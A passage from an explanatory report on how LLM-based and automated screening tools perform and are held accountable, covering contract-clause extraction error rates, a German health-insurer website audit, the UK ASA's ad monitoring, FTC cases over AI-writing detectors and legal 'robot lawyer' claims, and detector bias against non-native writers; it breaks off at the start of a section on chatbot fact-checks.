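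The results are weak evidence about current models, since all four models tested are now old. Some of the legal faults are also debatable. In one sample alteration, contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to comply with zoning laws instead of having to comply. This weakens the contract, but the zoning laws still apply. One legal expert confirmed that the types of fault were realistic, but specialists in language technology, not lawyers, checked the individual alterations.

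### What the 58.6% error rate measures

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested LLMs on a more basic skill, reporting what a contract contains. It gave four models the 510 contracts in CUAD and asked them to find every clause belonging to any of 41 types. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared their answers with CUAD's expert annotations.

The four models had similar overall error rates, from 50.9% to 56.5% of the clauses they correctly detected. The rates varied more by type of content, from 29% to 35% for dates and periods to 65% to 74% for obligations and for numeric terms such as liability caps. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B both had error rates of about 52%, but GPT-5.2 more often added conditions and Qwen3-32B more often left them out. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to notice because the output contains no condition to check against the contract.

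Yadav and Gurugubelli then had several copies of a smaller model, Gemma 4, debate each extracted clause. This was their best configuration by average rank, and the source of the 58.6%. They describe it as the share of "detected clause contents" that contradicted the source, but their formula counts something broader:

(misreported clauses + invented clauses) ÷ all clauses the system reported

The system reported about 1,580 clauses in 120 contracts, and 58.6% of these reports were wrong. It misreported 641 real clauses and invented another 287. Among the roughly 1,300 real clauses it detected, the error rate was about 49%. Neither percentage includes the clauses it missed, which were 14.4% of those present.

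The true error rate may be considerably lower than 49%. The model acting as judge was given only the system's answer and the expert's annotation, not the contract, and had to mark the answer wrong if either contained an exception that the other lacked. An answer that correctly quoted more of the contract than the expert had marked could therefore count as an error. Yadav and Gurugubelli acknowledge that nobody compared the judge's decisions with those of human experts. Still, the error rate would have to be much lower than 49% before a consumer could rely on the answers.

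The debate cut invented clauses from 524 to 287 but barely reduced misreported ones, from 642 to 641. The copy that challenged each answer and the copy that defended it ended up agreeing 99.94% of the time. This supports the earlier point about lawyers who use one AI to check another's work. A copy of the same model can detect an invented clause by searching the contract for it, but it tends to misread a real clause the same way the first copy did.

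Yadav and Gurugubelli say that such systems should inform qualified human review, not replace it. They advise against letting one work autonomously unless its operators:

- measure its errors again, by type, on documents like those it will handle;
- have people review every flagged clause that concerns an obligation or a number;
- disclose that overall accuracy does not set a limit on the legal risk.

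The second condition does not help with clauses that the system misses. In the main test, Llama 3.3 missed 52.8% of numeric clauses, and a reviewer who read only the clauses it flagged would never see them. An authority could address this by also reading a sample of unflagged text. A consumer with one contract cannot realistically meet even the first condition.

### A right to change the price

Suppose a streaming service's terms say in paragraph 4 that the company may change the price at any time. Paragraph 11 says that the company will give 30 days' notice by email and that customers can cancel free of charge before the new price applies. Assume a court would find this arrangement fair. The numbers below are also invented.

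CLAUDETTE would probably flag paragraph 4 because its wording is typical of a unilateral change. An LLM could take paragraph 11 into account only if its instructions encourage this. ContractNerd's prompt requires the model to analyse each clause separately and never combine clauses. Sinkala and colleagues chose this rule to avoid confusing clauses, but here it could cause a false positive.

A consumer who believes the flag might choose a rival service at €18 a month instead of €15 and pay an extra €36 a year for no reason. Or they might sign up anyway and ignore the email about a price rise, thinking the clause does not bind them. They would then miss their chance to cancel and owe the higher price.

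Now suppose the contract has no paragraph 11 and the tool misses the clause. The service raises the price to €20 without notice, and the customer pays an extra €60 over the next year, unaware that they could challenge it. This loss is larger, but most customers would have lost the money without the tool too, because they would not have read the contract. The tool makes things worse only for someone who would otherwise have read the terms or asked for advice. False positives, by contrast, can mislead people who would never have worried about the clause.

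The consumer also has little reason to pay for a second opinion. If an hour with a lawyer costs €150, checking a flag costs more than the €60 at stake, even if the flag is right. So the consumer has to act on an unconfirmed flag or ignore it. The tool could make this choice easier by showing paragraph 11 next to paragraph 4, so that many people could see for themselves that they would get notice.

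An authority would consider the same clause's effect on all customers, who might number 100,000 and together lose €6 million a year. One of its lawyers could read the contract and dismiss a false flag in 15 minutes, for perhaps €25. Even if only one flag in 100 were right, finding an abusive clause would take 25 hours and cost €2,500, and consumers would never see the 99 false flags. Legal proceedings would cost far more, but would start only after a lawyer had confirmed the problem.

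It therefore makes sense for an authority to set its tool to flag more clauses, as long as its lawyers still read each flagged clause properly. That may be difficult after dozens of false flags in a row. A tool for consumers should flag fewer clauses and show the surrounding terms, even though it will miss more unfair ones. Consumers can also send a suspicious contract to people better able to check it. In Poland, they can send it to UOKiK, where ARBUZ can scan it and a lawyer can read paragraph 11.

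## Screening adverts and health insurers' websites

A company never hears about a false flag that a regulator's lawyer reads and dismisses, but customers may believe one that is published with the company's name. Two projects that screen public text on a large scale, one covering German health insurers' websites and the other British adverts, take different precautions against this harm.

### From 56,198 pages to 21,452 cases

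Most people in Germany get their health cover from statutory insurance funds, whose websites explain illnesses, treatments and what the fund will pay for. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes an audit of 84 of these sites, some of which belong to the same fund.

Suppose a page promises that the fund pays for osteopathy, but the fund's bylaws cover only three sessions a year and require a doctor's note. The example is invented, but Möller's system produced 1,438 records about the conditions attached to promised benefits, spread over 47 sites. Such a page would go through five stages:

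1. Fixed rules screen the page for passages that may need review. They keep signs of AI authorship separate from signs of a medical or legal problem, because an AI-written page can be right and a human-written one wrong.
2. A cheap LLM filter decides whether the page needs a closer look.
3. A second LLM review reads the page in depth, with extracts from the relevant law or bylaws where needed. It writes a record for each doubtful passage, with a quotation and its context.
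4. Ordinary code checks the evidence in each record and looks for the quotation in the page's text. It removes or downgrades records with too little support.
5. A person checks the quotation, its context, the legal or medical source and the best counterargument, with help from a specialist if necessary. Here the counterargument might be that the page gives the three-session limit further down.

Möller sets out what he thinks each stage allows him to claim:

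| Stage | Result | What Möller claims |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and cheap filter | 18,215 pages sent to in-depth review, 37,983 given lower priority | Every page has a recorded status, but not every page got the same scrutiny |
| In-depth LLM review | 35,998 records | These passages need further assessment; they are not confirmed errors |
| Evidence checks | Quotation found for 31,347 records, not found for 4,631, status missing for 20 | The quoted words were on the page, whether or not they are correct |
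| Selection for case review | 21,452 records | This is how much work reviewers would have |
| Human adjudication | No results published | Only a case that passes this stage can support a public claim about a page or an insurer |

Möller does not report how many pages the rules passed to the cheap filter or how many records the evidence checks removed.

The Default Assistant in Los Angeles discards any extract that its code cannot find in the file. Möller's system keeps such records but marks them for review before any public use. About 13% of the quotations fell into this group, because either the model had changed the words or the software had captured the page badly. The share was about a third for alleged contradictions.

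Finding the quotation also does not help when the page and the model are both out of date. If a fund's duties changed last month, an old page may look correct to an LLM trained before the change. Möller therefore added selected recent changes in law and medicine, and pages affected by them go to a source check. He says this safeguard is not exhaustive.

At 15 minutes each, the 21,452 cases would take one person more than three years, and many might be trivial. Möller had two LLMs sort 182 flagged cases, and each put more than half of them in the lowest category, for cases with too little value to pursue for now. Both models marked the same single case to keep without a further source check. Some of the 182 came from routes designed to catch weak suspicions, so the proportions may not hold for the whole queue. But they are a good reason not to divide 35,998 records by 84 sites and conclude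 that the average insurer's website has more than 400 errors.

### How the ASA screens adverts

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is the UK's independent advertising regulator. Its partner, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), writes the advertising code. Unlike Möller, both bodies regularly act on what their software finds.

The Active Ad Monitoring system collects paid ads from social media, search engines and websites, along with influencers' posts. AI models select the ads relevant to a topic, such as gambling, and then flag those that may break the rules. ASA experts review the flagged ads and decide whether to act.

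The system processed 59.6 million ads in 2025, up from 28 million in 2024, according to the ASA's *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. The *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025* links the system to 36 regulatory projects. Advertisers amended or withdrew 22,383 ads that year because of ASA and CAP's work. That total includes ads the public complained about, and the ASA does not say how many of the ads its software found.

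The number of ads scanned is a poor measure of what the system achieves. It doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the number of ads amended or withdrawn fell by 34%, from the 33,903 reported in the ASA's *Annual Report 2024*. All but 399 of the 2025 total concerned prescription-only medicines. The ASA's data science work identified the cases behind 68 of its 298 formal rulings in 2025, which is a better sign of the system's influence.

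### Ads for weight-loss medicines

UK law bans the advertising of prescription-only medicines to the public. Between February 2025 and January 2026, the ASA used the system to monitor 44 advertisers across Google, Meta, TikTok and display advertising. It captured over 95,000 different paid ads, of which about 35,000 concerned weight management.

CAP's *Weight-loss prescription-only medicines* explains that the software compared ads with the relevant rule, earlier rulings and CAP's enforcement notices, which are warnings to a whole sector. People reviewed the ads the software flagged and judged that about 900, from 38 advertisers, were likely to break the rules.

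Some of these ads named Wegovy, Mounjaro or Ozempic, so ordinary software could find them with a word search. Others were less direct. One, which the ASA banned in July 2025, showed part of an injection pen, mentioned a "once-a-week" treatment and offered 10% off. The ruling helped to establish that an ad can promote a prescription-only medicine without naming it. A model needs examples like this to recognise similar ads, and people have to rule on those examples first.

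When monitoring began, 7% of the ads were likely to break the rules. The share fell to 4% after CAP issued an enforcement notice in April, and to 1% after another in September. This is fairly good evidence that the notices and rulings worked, because the falls followed them closely. If the software had missed a third of the breaches throughout, the true share would still have fallen, from about 10.5% to 1.5%. But the real decline could be smaller if advertisers replaced obvious wording with hints that the model is worse at recognising. The ASA's *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines* mentions new "grey area" approaches, such as promotional pricing, and a higher risk in unpaid content from influencers and affiliates. The 99% compliance rate covers only the paid ads the ASA monitored.

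About 97% of the weight-management ads raised no confirmed concern, but 86% of the advertisers had at least one ad that did. Either figure could make an accurate headline, but the two would give very different impressions. The second counts a company with one such ad the same as a company with a hundred.

### Who checks the unflagged items

Möller does not report that anyone read a sample of the 37,983 lower-priority pages in the German audit. Möller instead gave 300 of them to another LLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which flagged a possible need for review on 58 pages and a more serious need on 42.

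Möller deliberately chose mostly higher-risk pages for the 300, such as those with medical or legal content, rather than a random sample. Gemini found something on only one of the 30 pages from the general low-risk group. The result also depended heavily on the model. When two other LLMs read 100 of the 300 pages, one put 31 in the serious category and the other put 7. Möller rightly says that the test cannot show how many problems the workflow missed, but it does show that a "lower priority" label does not mean a page has been checked and found sound.

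Having specialists read a random sample would answer the question better and need not be expensive. Suppose they spent 50 hours reading 300 random lower-priority pages, at ten minutes each, and found serious faults on six. The best estimate would be about 760 faulty pages among all 37,983, with a plausible range of roughly 350 to 1,630. That is imprecise, but a fund could use it to judge whether the pages nobody has read are a small problem or a large one.

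The ASA did check some unflagged ads in a trial on alcohol advertising, described in its *Pulse Report* (2025). An LLM assessed nearly 6,000 ads from one month against all the alcohol rules, using instructions that included past rulings and advice on interpretation. Experts reviewed every flag, and the ASA tested a sample of the ads that the model had passed. The ASA does not give the sample's size or say whether it was random.

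Other ASA projects seem to rely on the model's negative results. ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026) covers 4,841 ads with faces. Under the rules, nobody shown drinking, gambling or playing a significant role may look under 25. The software flagged ads showing anyone who might be under 30, a sensible margin because age estimates are uncertain, and experts then reviewed those ads. The ASA rated 90.6% of the 4,841 ads as unlikely to break the rules, but it describes no human check of the ads that the model classified as showing only older people.

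### What the error rates mean

In the alcohol trial, the ASA estimated a precision of about 40% and a recall of about 65%. Publishing both figures makes the trial much easier to judge. Poland's consumer authority has not published both for its contract checker.

The ASA found that roughly 4% of ads for alcoholic drinks were likely or borderline breaches. At that rate, about 240 of 6,000 ads would have a possible problem. The model would flag 390 ads, 156 of them correctly, and miss the other 84 problem ads. These figures exclude ads for alcohol-free products, which had far more problems. Experts would review 390 ads instead of 6,000 and still find about two-thirds of the problems, which makes the model worthwhile for a regulator choosing where to look.

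The flags are far too unreliable to publish directly, since six in ten would be wrong. The rest include borderline cases, which were about as common as likely breaches, so perhaps only one flag in five pointed to a likely breach.

The recall figure is also less certain than it looks. If the ASA had checked 300 random unflagged ads, it would have expected to find a problem in only four or five. If it had found four, the true recall could plausibly be between about 45% and 84%. The ASA gives a margin of error for its compliance rates but not for recall. It also counts 101 likely breaches without making clear whether its experts found them all or the figure includes an estimate of missed ads.

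These rates would not apply to other markets, because the share of ads that break the rules differs so much. The ASA found that only 11.5% of the ads it assessed for liquid Brazilian butt lifts, a cosmetic procedure, complied with its rules on social responsibility, so a program that flagged every one of them would be right almost nine times in ten.

Gambling ads are close to the other extreme. The ASA's *All eyes on the World Cup* describes a newer LLM agent that checks over 10,000 paid ads a month and looks up past rulings before flagging an ad. By the summer of 2026, the ASA had acted on 17 ads that its AI systems had found that year, or about three a month. If the agent wrongly flagged 0.5% of 10,000 ads, the experts would get 50 false flags a month along with those three. The ASA says the newer tools are more accurate but gives no figures. Its performance indicators for 2025 count ads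 scanned, projects and rulings but don't include an error rate.

Möller publishes no error rate. His two LLMs agreed on 75.8% of the 182 cases, but he does not treat this as evidence that either was right. Nobody outside his project can repeat the screening, because the code and prompts are proprietary.

Both organisations also have an interest in the results. Möller is developing a paid audit and advisory service for these insurers' websites, and a long list of possible problems could help to sell it. The advertising industry funds the ASA through a levy on advertising spending, and would presumably like to hear that 96% of alcohol ads comply. These interests don't show that the numbers are wrong, but an outside team could settle much of the doubt by labelling a random sample of flagged and unflagged items without knowing which had been flagged.

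### Answering before publication

An advertiser under formal ASA investigation can respond twice before anything is published. The ASA's *Non-broadcast Complaint Handling Procedures*, revised in May 2026, set out broadly the same process whether a member of the public complained or the ASA started the case itself. The advertiser usually has seven working days to respond and supply evidence, or five in standard cases about harm or offence. It later sees a draft recommendation and normally has five working days to comment.

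The 12 members of the ASA Council then decide. Two-thirds have no background in advertising. There is no oral hearing, so a firm has to make its whole case in writing. The ASA's published ruling can disclose how the case began. In one ruling on food supplements for weight loss, the ASA states that its AI system identified the ads.

The timing of reviews is a weakness. Advertisers have 21 days from the decision letter to ask for an independent review, but the ASA usually publishes its ruling within 14 days of the decision and suspends publication only in exceptional cases. An advertiser that wins its review may therefore already have been publicly named for weeks. The ASA republishes a reversed ruling with a note about the change, but some people will have seen only the first version.

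The ASA can also name firms without a ruling. If an advertiser informally agrees to change or withdraw an ad, the ASA closes the case and publishes the advertiser's name on its website. A small company might accept this to avoid months of correspondence, even if it thinks the ad was lawful. Such an agreement is not a finding by the Council.

The ASA is more cautious about naming advertisers in its monitoring reports. The alcohol report uses invented ads modelled on real ones, and the ASA follows up with the real advertisers separately. In the project on young people in ads, the ASA formally investigated one alcohol advertiser, upheld the case and named the advertiser in a ruling. It contacted the other advertisers with clear breaches and obtained assurances about future age checks, but did not name those advertisers in the report.

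A figure about a whole sector is still an accusation, even if it names no companies. The alcohol report found possible problems in about 48% of ads for alcohol-free drinks, almost always because the alcohol content was missing or unclear. An individual brewer cannot rebut that overall figure. The risk of error is fairly low here, because a reviewer can see the whole ad and check whether the alcohol content is stated. It is much harder to confirm that an insurer never mentions a condition, since the condition may be on another page.

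Möller names no insurer and publishes no ranking. Before anyone makes a public claim about an insurer, he requires a quotation located on the page with its context preserved, an official source where applicable, a review of counterarguments and a documented human decision. These requirements are demanding, but they do not include asking the insurer. Reviewers have to think of counterarguments themselves, even though the insurer's staff might know immediately that the osteopathy limit is on a linked page.

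Sending each record to the insurer first would therefore catch some false positives with little effort. It could also supply some of the data the audit lacks, since Möller wants future work to track whether records lead to a correction, a clarification, a rejection or nothing. The auditor might have to look for the right person to contact, though. In an exploratory, largely automated check, Möller found a clear public channel for reporting content errors on only 6 of the 84 sites, and a partial one on 26.

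## AI-writing detectors and false claims of accuracy

AI-writing detectors are audit tools that check whether a person or an LLM wrote a text. Their flags are unusually hard to confirm because the text doesn't record who wrote it. An insurer wrongly flagged for omitting a condition can point to the page that states it, but a student whose essay is wrongly flagged as machine-written has nothing similar to point to. The person reading the flag has to rely mostly on the detector's error rates, which often come from the company selling it.

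### How a detector scores text

Some detectors measure how predictable a text's words are. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, so it can calculate how likely it would have been to choose each word in a finished essay. The usual summary is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If the model gave every word a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. A low perplexity suggests machine writing, since LLMs tend to choose likely words.

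Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers train a model on many texts labelled as human-written or AI-written, and the model learns whatever distinguishes the two groups.

An AI-writing detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags the text. Suppose a university tests a detector on 1,000 honest essays and 1,000 AI-written ones. At a low threshold, it flags 950 of the AI essays and 40 of the honest ones. At a high threshold, it flags 800 of the AI essays and 5 of the honest ones. Accuracy is 95.5% at the low threshold and about 90% at the high one, but a university that punishes students on the basis of flags should prefer the high threshold, because it would wrongly accuse 5 students instead of 40. An advertised accuracy figure doesn't show which kind of error the seller has chosen to reduce.

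### The case against Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case in 2025 against Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold an AI Content Detector to marketers, students and other writers. The detector highlighted sentences in red, orange or green according to how "robotic" they sounded. A limited version was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

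Until June 2024, Workado advertised that its AI-writing detector could tell human from AI text with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some places. It claimed to have trained the tool on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries, and said the tool could recognise writing from systems including ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

According to the FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, the company used a free model called RoBERTa-academic-detector, which students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis. Workado had not built or trained the model itself. The students had trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries or text from the other AI systems.

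The students had tested their model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture of the two, and published all the results. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the academic test. On non-academic text written by humans and AI, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

Most of this gap comes from the training data. Research abstracts are short, formal and similar in structure. A classifier can learn to separate ChatGPT's abstracts from human ones by small differences that have no equivalent in an advert for running shoes, so an AI-written advert may pass as human. Workado never tested the detector on marketing copy and other plain text, which made up most of what its customers submitted.

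### What the 53% measures

In its April 2025 press release, the FTC called 53% the model's accuracy rate on general-purpose content. In the complaint, however, 53% is the model's recall, the share of AI-written, non-academic texts that it detected. Its accuracy on non-academic content was as high as 74.5%.

The difference matters for estimating how often the tool wrongly flagged human writing as AI-generated. If the 74.5% and 53.2% figures came from the same test, and half the texts in it were human, the model would have correctly identified about 96% of the human texts and wrongly flagged about one in 24. The FTC wrote that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" at recognising AI-generated marketing copy. That is fair for that task, but a coin toss would also have wrongly flagged about half of the human texts.

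The FTC's complaint opens with the harm to a student wrongly accused of cheating, but gives no false positive rate. Its strongest figure is for AI text that the detector failed to flag. Those errors matter to marketers who write with AI and want to know whether a search engine will notice. Workado also sought these customers, advertising a version that could turn AI text into "undetectable AI content". If other detectors were better, a marketer who relied on a green result, indicating human writing, would have been misled about half the time.

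Workado advertised false positives as a strength of its detector, which it said was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". That might help someone polishing a blog post, but it would mislead a lecturer who used the same red highlighting to judge an essay.

### What Workado has to do now

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 allows the company to make a claim about how well its detectors work only if the claim is not misleading and rests on competent and reliable evidence. Such evidence means tests or other research that qualified people have carried out objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

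Workado must have evidence of sufficient quality, quantity and timeliness each time it repeats a claim. Requiring timely evidence is sensible for this product because a detector tested on the chatbots of 2023 may miss text from those of 2026, so an accuracy figure can become false even if the advert stays the same.

Workado must also keep the records behind any such claim. They include:

- the test data, where they came from and how many texts belong to each class;
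- how the company kept training texts out of the test;
- why the test data suit the way customers will use the product;
- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which count the right and wrong answers for each class.

The third item addresses the main mistake in the case. To comply, Workado would have had to explain in writing why research abstracts were a suitable test for marketing copy.

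Workado must email every subscriber about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. The order normally lasts 20 years. It includes no fine or refunds and sets no minimum accuracy, so Workado could still sell the same detector if it advertised the real accuracy figures.

The order also doesn't make Workado publish its evidence, although the FTC seems to have intended this at one stage. The FTC told the public in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that Workado would have to post a statement describing its evidence within a day of making a claim. The proposed order, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), contains no such requirement. It refers to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", but that provision isn't in the order. The final version keeps the same stray reference.

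Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to further require independent testing. The second group also wanted the company to show the detector's efficacy on its website. The FTC refused both requests, saying the ban on unsupported claims and the duty to keep evidence already covered the alleged conduct. This leaves checking to the FTC, because a school choosing a detector can't demand the company's records and has to trust the agency to notice an unreliable accuracy figure.

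### Two tools sold as compliance checks

The FTC used much the same standard of evidence against two companies whose products were supposed to find or fix legal problems.

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". One feature was meant to check a small business's website for hundreds of violations of federal and state law, using only the customer's email address. The company warned that such violations could cost the owner $125,000 in legal fees. The FTC alleges in its *Complaint* against DoNotPay that the tool did no such analysis from an email address.

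The FTC also alleges that DoNotPay's staff never tested the quality of most of its legal features, and that the company neither employed nor hired lawyers to test them. Its website carried a quotation from the Los Angeles Times that compared the product favourably with human lawyers, but a high-school student had written it for a section of the newspaper's site where young people post their own work.

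Buyers of Workado's detector could have found the students' published results if they had known which model it used, but DoNotPay's customers had no test to look up. A shop owner told that her website broke the law would have had to pay a lawyer to check, which is the expense the product promised to save her.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 14 January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company must not misrepresent its ability to check a website or any other document for legal violations, and it needs competent and reliable evidence before claiming that a product works like a human lawyer. These restrictions would cover most of the contract and citation checkers in earlier sections if DoNotPay sold them, but the order binds only DoNotPay.

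The other company, accessiBe, sold a plug-in called accessWidget that was meant to find and repair faults that made websites hard for people with disabilities to use. The company promised that its AI would bring any site into line with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, within 48 hours and then rescan it every day. The cheapest plan cost $490 a year.

Promising compliance is a much bolder claim than 98% accuracy, because a site that fails one relevant requirement at the standard's basic or middle level doesn't comply. The tool would have to catch and fix every such fault. The FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe lists many faults that remained on sites using the plug-in. Blind visitors rely on software that reads out a hidden description of each image. For a picture of lemon-Dijon chicken on a white plate, the description was "cooked food on green ceramic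 plate". On another site, the software read a five-star rating as a "previous" button.

Contrary to accessiBe's advertising, web accessibility experts cited by the FTC say that no automated tool alone can establish whether a site meets the standard, and that a person has to test it by hand. When the company's own testers did this, they found errors on nearly every site they examined. The company also paid for articles that looked like independent reviews, including one that cost $1,900, so a buyer who searched for outside evidence might have found more of its advertising.

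AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company must tell customers before they pay that its plug-in won't fix pages on outside domains, such as a separate booking site, unless those domains use it too. Mondaq dates the final order to 21 April 2025. The FTC announced that all three commissioners had approved the order.

These three cases differ in how much the companies knew. Workado had test results for the wrong kind of text, DoNotPay had almost no tests, and accessiBe had tests that contradicted its advertising. A performance claim can be unlawful because it is false or because the seller had no adequate basis for it when making it, so the FTC didn't have to prove the same thing in each case. DoNotPay, for example, could not defend itself by saying that nobody had shown its letters to be bad.

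### Will the FTC keep these orders?

The FTC has since become less willing to police AI companies. On 22 December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, saying that the complaint didn't meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened innovation. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes this as the first FTC action to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under the plan, the FTC is to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or drop those that unduly burden AI innovation.

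The review could therefore reach Workado, DoNotPay and accessiBe. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that little should be considered safe, given how many old orders the FTC reopened in 2025. I think the Workado order is safer than that suggests. In Rytr, the FTC objected to condemning a tool because someone might misuse it, whereas Workado made a specific claim about its own product that its own source contradicted. The FTC also finalised the Workado order a month after the Action Plan came out, under the same chairman who had proposed the order.

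Most detector companies aren't under an FTC order, so the agency's general policy in 2026 matters more to most buyers than the fate of these orders. A December 2025 presidential order required the FTC to issue a statement on how its rules against unfair and deceptive practices apply to AI. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expected the statement in the first quarter of 2026. If the FTC asks for less evidence in future cases, other sellers will have less reason to run the tests that Workado skipped.

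### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known evidence that AI-writing detectors are unfair comes from a 2023 paper that is now mainly of historical interest. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, and all seven flagged 18. The same detectors classified nearly all of a set of essays by American eighth-graders as human-written.

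The researchers attributed this to low perplexity, which means that an LLM can easily predict the words in a text. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and more common phrases, so their writing is more predictable. When the team had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 11.6%, which suggests that students could reduce their risk of being accused of using AI by having ChatGPT revise their work.

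The comparison was imperfect because the two groups differed in age and had answered different questions. It also covered only seven tools from early 2023 and left out Turnitin, which many universities use. But a gap that large is hard to explain by essay topics alone.

Later work showed that the bias can be avoided. In 2024, researchers at ETS, which runs TOEFL and the GRE graduate admissions test, built detectors for GRE essays, using perplexity among other features. They reported near-perfect accuracy and no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. They had trained the detectors on the same kind of essay they tested them on, an advantage Workado's model lacked. A university that bought one of these detectors for lab reports would need to test it again on lab reports.

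In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), University of Chicago economists Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) with a free one based on RoBERTa, the model family Workado used. The texts covered several genres and lengths, and the AI passages came from several models. The commercial detectors did better than the free one. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on passages of under 50 words and on AI text that other software had disguised.

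They also propose that an institution buying a detector first decide what share of human-written texts it can accept being flagged, then compare how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. Pangram was the only detector that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. This is a much better way to choose a detector than comparing advertised accuracy, because the limit reflects how much a false accusation harms the institution's own students.

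Claims that detectors don't work, or that they flag most foreign students, are therefore out of date. But Jabarian and Imas sorted their texts by genre and length, not by the writer's first language, so a low overall false-flag rate could hide a higher one for a small group. If 5% of writers were non-native and the detector wrongly flagged 6% of their texts and 0.2% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be just under 0.5%. Even if the rate were 0.5% for every group, a university that scans 50,000 honest essays a year would get 250 false flags.

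### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

When a detector flags a text, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In October 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on internal documents from Australian Catholic University, which had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged academic misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them concerning AI use. The university had been using Turnitin's AI detector. It told the ABC that the figures were substantially overstated and that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation.

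Students were cleared in a quarter of the 6,000 referrals, or 1,500 cases. The detector wasn't necessarily wrong in all of them, since some cases had nothing to do with AI and some guilty students may have been cleared for lack of evidence. Nor do the other 4,500 cases show that it was right, because they would include any innocent student who couldn't prove their innocence.

One of the students the ABC interviewed was in the final year of a nursing degree and applying for jobs when the university accused her. It took six months to clear her. During that time her transcript listed results as withheld, which she believes was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate position. Other students said they had to hand over handwritten notes and internet search histories to show they had done the work. One said he complied because he would otherwise have had to pay to repeat the unit.

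The university said that it dismissed any case in which the Turnitin report was the only evidence. But a score was still enough to start a case, and the student's degree was on hold while they answered it. The student had to reconstruct how they had written the essay from drafts and browser records that nobody had told them to keep, while the university didn't need to show how it had been written. An honest student who writes in one sitting and saves over the same file would have very little evidence to offer.

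Turnitin's percentage is also easy to misread. It is an estimate of how much of the text AI wrote, but a lecturer who sees 84% may take it as an 84% chance that the student cheated. To estimate that chance, the lecturer would need the detector's error rates and some idea of how many students in the class use AI.

ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025. This ended the false flags but did nothing about students who do submit AI work, and lecturers who rely on their own impressions may also accuse the wrong people. A university that keeps a detector would treat students more fairly by releasing results as normal until someone finds evidence other than the score. A short conversation with the student about the essay would often provide evidence for or against AI use, and takes less time than going through a search history.

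### What a seller should publish

The records Workado must keep are a good basis for what every detector company should publish on its website. Companies already need most of these records to support their claims, so publishing them would cost little.

The seller of an AI-writing detector should describe its test texts by genre, length and date, and name the AI models that wrote the AI-generated half. It should also release at least a sample of the texts and let outsiders test the detector on their own. With this information, buyers would have seen that Workado's 98.3% accuracy figure came from research abstracts.

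Sellers of AI-writing detectors should report both the false positive and false negative rates, with the counts behind them. If a detector flags none of 91 human texts, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. To support a claim of less than 0.5%, the seller needs about 600 human texts with no false flags, and more if there are any.

The same arithmetic applies to each group's error rate. A company that says its tool is fair to non-native writers should have tested it on at least several hundred of their texts, not on a few dozen in a larger set. It should also report error rates for short texts and for texts that a person wrote and then corrected with a grammar tool, since universities may allow such corrections.

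A detector's published error rates have to come from the threshold customers get. If customers can change the threshold, the seller should publish the false positive and false negative rates at each setting. Otherwise a company could advertise accurate figures from different settings, taking the false positive rate from a strict threshold and the detection rate from a loose one.

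## Chatbot fact-checks shown to the public

When someone asks a chatbot whether a news story is true, nobody else normally checks the answer, whereas a student wrongly flagged by an AI-writing detector can usually put their case to a lecturer. On X (formerly Twitter), users can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and get a public reply, but few people see most of these replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the median reply in a sample of 169,137 from spring 2025 had only 44 views. The person who asked is therefore often the only one likely to notice a mistake, and they may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

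### ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 headlines

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on how people respond to chatbot fact-checks. PNAS published the paper in December 2024. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and main analyses in advance.

Researchers showed 2,159 people in the US the same 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half were false, and within each half, equal numbers favoured Democrats and Republicans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it. The researchers divided both sets into four groups. One group saw only the headlines, one also saw ChatGPT's answer under each headline, one could click to see that answer, and one saw a fact-check written by a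 person.

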